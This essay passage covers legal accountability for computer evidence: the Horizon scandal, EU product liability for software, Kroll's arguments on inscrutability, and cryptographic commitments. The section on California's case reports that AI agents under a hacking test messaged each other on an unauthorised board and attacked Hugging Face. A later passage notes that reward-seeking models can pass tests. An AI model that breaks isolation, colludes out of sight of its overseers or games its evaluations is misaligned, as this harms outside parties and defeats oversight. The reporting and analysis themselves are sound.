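The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption in January 2025. It had not changed the law by February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. She withdrew it and proposed another in March. The new amendment would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure (Hansard).

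In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The committee's agenda describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so the draft would leave the presumption in place. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, did not include even this modest change.

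The main objection to abolishing the presumption is practical. Almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in each one that the computer worked. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, argued in Hansard that if computer evidence is so common, it is all the more important that courts can test it. The March amendment largely met the objection, because it would have admitted unchallenged evidence without further proof. Lord Arbuthnot also read out the minister's own summary of stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and observed that criminal justice in those countries still functioned.

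Simply restoring section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords ruled that a store detective could satisfy the section by testifying that the shop's tills had been working properly, even though she was not a computer expert. Fujitsu could easily have supplied a witness to say that Horizon had been working properly.

Access to the maker's records would have helped the defence more. A group that included Stephen Mason, Harold Thimbleby and the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood proposed that prosecutors first disclose records of the system's known faults, audits and repairs, and then prove reliability if those records cast doubt on it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny, with the burden on prosecutors. A court could then accept a text message quickly but examine a complex accounting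 system closely.

### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can bring a civil claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

The claimant normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 9 helps her when the evidence is hidden. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present technical evidence in a form people can understand, so handing over millions of unexplained log entries may not be enough.

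Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume what the claimant cannot prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
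| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a program that controls an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose. She obtains the logs, but they do not show why the program set that dose, and her expert cannot interpret the program's trained model. The Directive's introduction gives machine learning and the need to explain the inner workings of an AI system as examples of such difficulty. She still has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps by ruling out a mistake of her own and finding similar overdoses among other patients. If she does, the maker has to prove that the pump was not defective or did not cause the harm.

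The rule in the last row changes who loses when nobody can explain a machine. Horizon's obscurity helped the party that relied on the system, because of the English presumption. Under the Directive, a maker that cannot explain its product may be unable to rebut the claim, so it has a reason to keep good logs and build systems it can examine. Makers also cannot use a licence to escape this liability, so the Directive removes Nissenbaum's fourth barrier for the harms it covers.

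Those harms are limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the victim did not use for work. A lost job, a false debt or a wrongful conviction does not count by itself, so similar rules in Britain would have done little for most subpostmasters. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers of trained models are likely to rely on it, but they would have to show more than their own ignorance of the defect.

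### California's case against OpenAI

A pending American case may show how a court treats harm that a developer says it did not expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

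Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how it is described. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Few people would have predicted that sequence, but it is much easier to foresee that agents being tested on hacking might attack something outside the test. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact course of events was.

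If the court takes the broader description, OpenAI's inability to predict its agents' individual steps will be a weak defence. A narrow description would give developers more protection the less they understood their models. OpenAI's records from before July will probably matter as well. Fortune reported in October that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If OpenAI knew about them before the attack, California can argue that it had been warned.

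### Kroll's objection

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, rejected the idea that some computer systems are too opaque for anyone to answer for them. He called this a "category error" because those who believe it look for responsibility in the machinery and overlook the people who chose to use it. Anyone who puts a system into service has decided that it is good enough for some purpose. They must have had reasons, and a court or regulator can ask what they were.

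Kroll listed questions to ask about a system: who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in use. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already prepare such documentation, called assurance cases, to convince a sceptical expert. If an organisation has no answers, Kroll would call its use of the system malpractice. He noted that we punish doctors for falling below a standard of care, although we do not expect them to foresee every outcome.

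An outsider who gets no answers can still measure results. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding on bail, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll pointed out that this disparity follows mathematically when arrest rates differ and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone. That requirement for scores is a design choice, and people could debate it once ProPublica had measured its result.

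He was sceptical of two popular remedies. Disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient, since the code does not contain the reasons for the design. Explanations of individual decisions can mislead, because a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Its explanation for each refusal could accurately cite the applicant's clothes. The lender should still reject the model, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could dress up.

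Kroll's argument fits Horizon well. Fujitsu had the logs, and engineers could trace many of the faults. Asking what Horizon was used for reveals more than any question about its code. An accounting system with occasional errors can be useful if staff investigate discrepancies and correct them. But the Post Office used the same figures to prove theft, which requires far greater reliability, and it never showed that Horizon was fit for that purpose. Kroll also observed that a system can remain opaque even when the data is available, because the authorities fail to act on it. Not every obstacle was a choice to conceal, since the Dalmellington fault went unrecognised for about five years, but the Post Office did choose to treat the absence of a known fault as proof of guilt.

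Kroll's claim that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained" is too strong for today's language models. Anthropic's researchers had full access to their own model and could still explain only a small part of what it did. Measuring outputs also has limits, because a reward-seeking model can pass the same tests as a well-behaved one. A credit model can be judged by whether it predicts repayment, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose to judge it by, since it may write poems, edit files and control other programs.

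These difficulties weaken Kroll's argument about responsibility less than his argument about understanding. A developer may be unable to explain why an agent attacked another company's computers, but people decided to run the agent, connect it to a network and rely on particular barriers. They can also choose to keep records. Kroll argued that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. If a developer stores the model, its inputs and its random choices, investigators can replay what happened, even if nobody can explain why it happened.

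The difficult part is deciding what standard of care to apply. If no reliable test for a dangerous tendency exists, a court cannot blame a developer for failing to run one, but it can ask why the developer gave the system so much power without such a test.

### Checking a procedure without disclosing it

Organisations often refuse to disclose their rules because the rules are trade secrets or because people could exploit them. A tax office that published exactly how it selects returns for audit would help cheats avoid one. Kroll and six colleagues showed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that an organisation can prove it followed a fixed rule while keeping the rule secret.

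One of their examples is the American visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel a draw because a programming error had picked about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. Under their proposal, an agency would do the following:

1. Before the draw, it publishes a commitment to its program and its secret data. A commitment is a number that works like a sealed envelope. It does not reveal what is inside, and the agency cannot change the contents later.
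2. It runs the program, using random numbers that neither the agency nor the applicants can control, and announces the results.
3. For each result, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program produced that result from the committed data but reveals nothing else about either.
4. Applicants and courts use their own software to check the proofs.

A small calculation shows how anyone can check a secret. It uses a kind of commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. To commit to a number, an office picks a random number as a mask and calculates

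commitment = remainder of (2^number × 3^mask) after dividing by 23

Suppose the office gives an applicant two secret scores, 3 and 4, and its rule is to add them. It picks the masks 5 and 4, so the commitments are 12 and 8. Later it announces that the scores total 7 and the masks total 9. The applicant multiplies the two commitments to get 96, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^7 × 3^9, which leaves the same remainder. The total matches the committed scores, but she has not learned that they were 3 and 4, because 2 and 5 would have passed the same check with suitable masks.

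With numbers this small, the office could cheat by later claiming it had committed to a score of 10, because a score of 10 with a mask of 0 also gives the commitment 12. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second score and mask that give the same commitment. Zero-knowledge proofs extend this kind of check from one addition to every step of a program.

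Such a proof does not show that the rule is fair or lawful, so someone with authority still has to examine the rule. Nor does it show that the data is true. If Horizon had come with a proof that it added up its entries correctly, the proof would have been valid at Dalmellington, where the entries did add up to £32,000 even though some of them were false. If each branch had kept a commitment to its entries at the end of every day, this could have revealed any transaction that Fujitsu inserted later, because the changed records would not have matched the commitment.

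A company can make the same kind of commitment to the weights of a trained model, although proofs about large models take a great deal of computing. The company could then prove that it judged every loan applicant with the same model. A rejected applicant would know that the company had followed its procedure, but not whether there was a good reason for the rejection.
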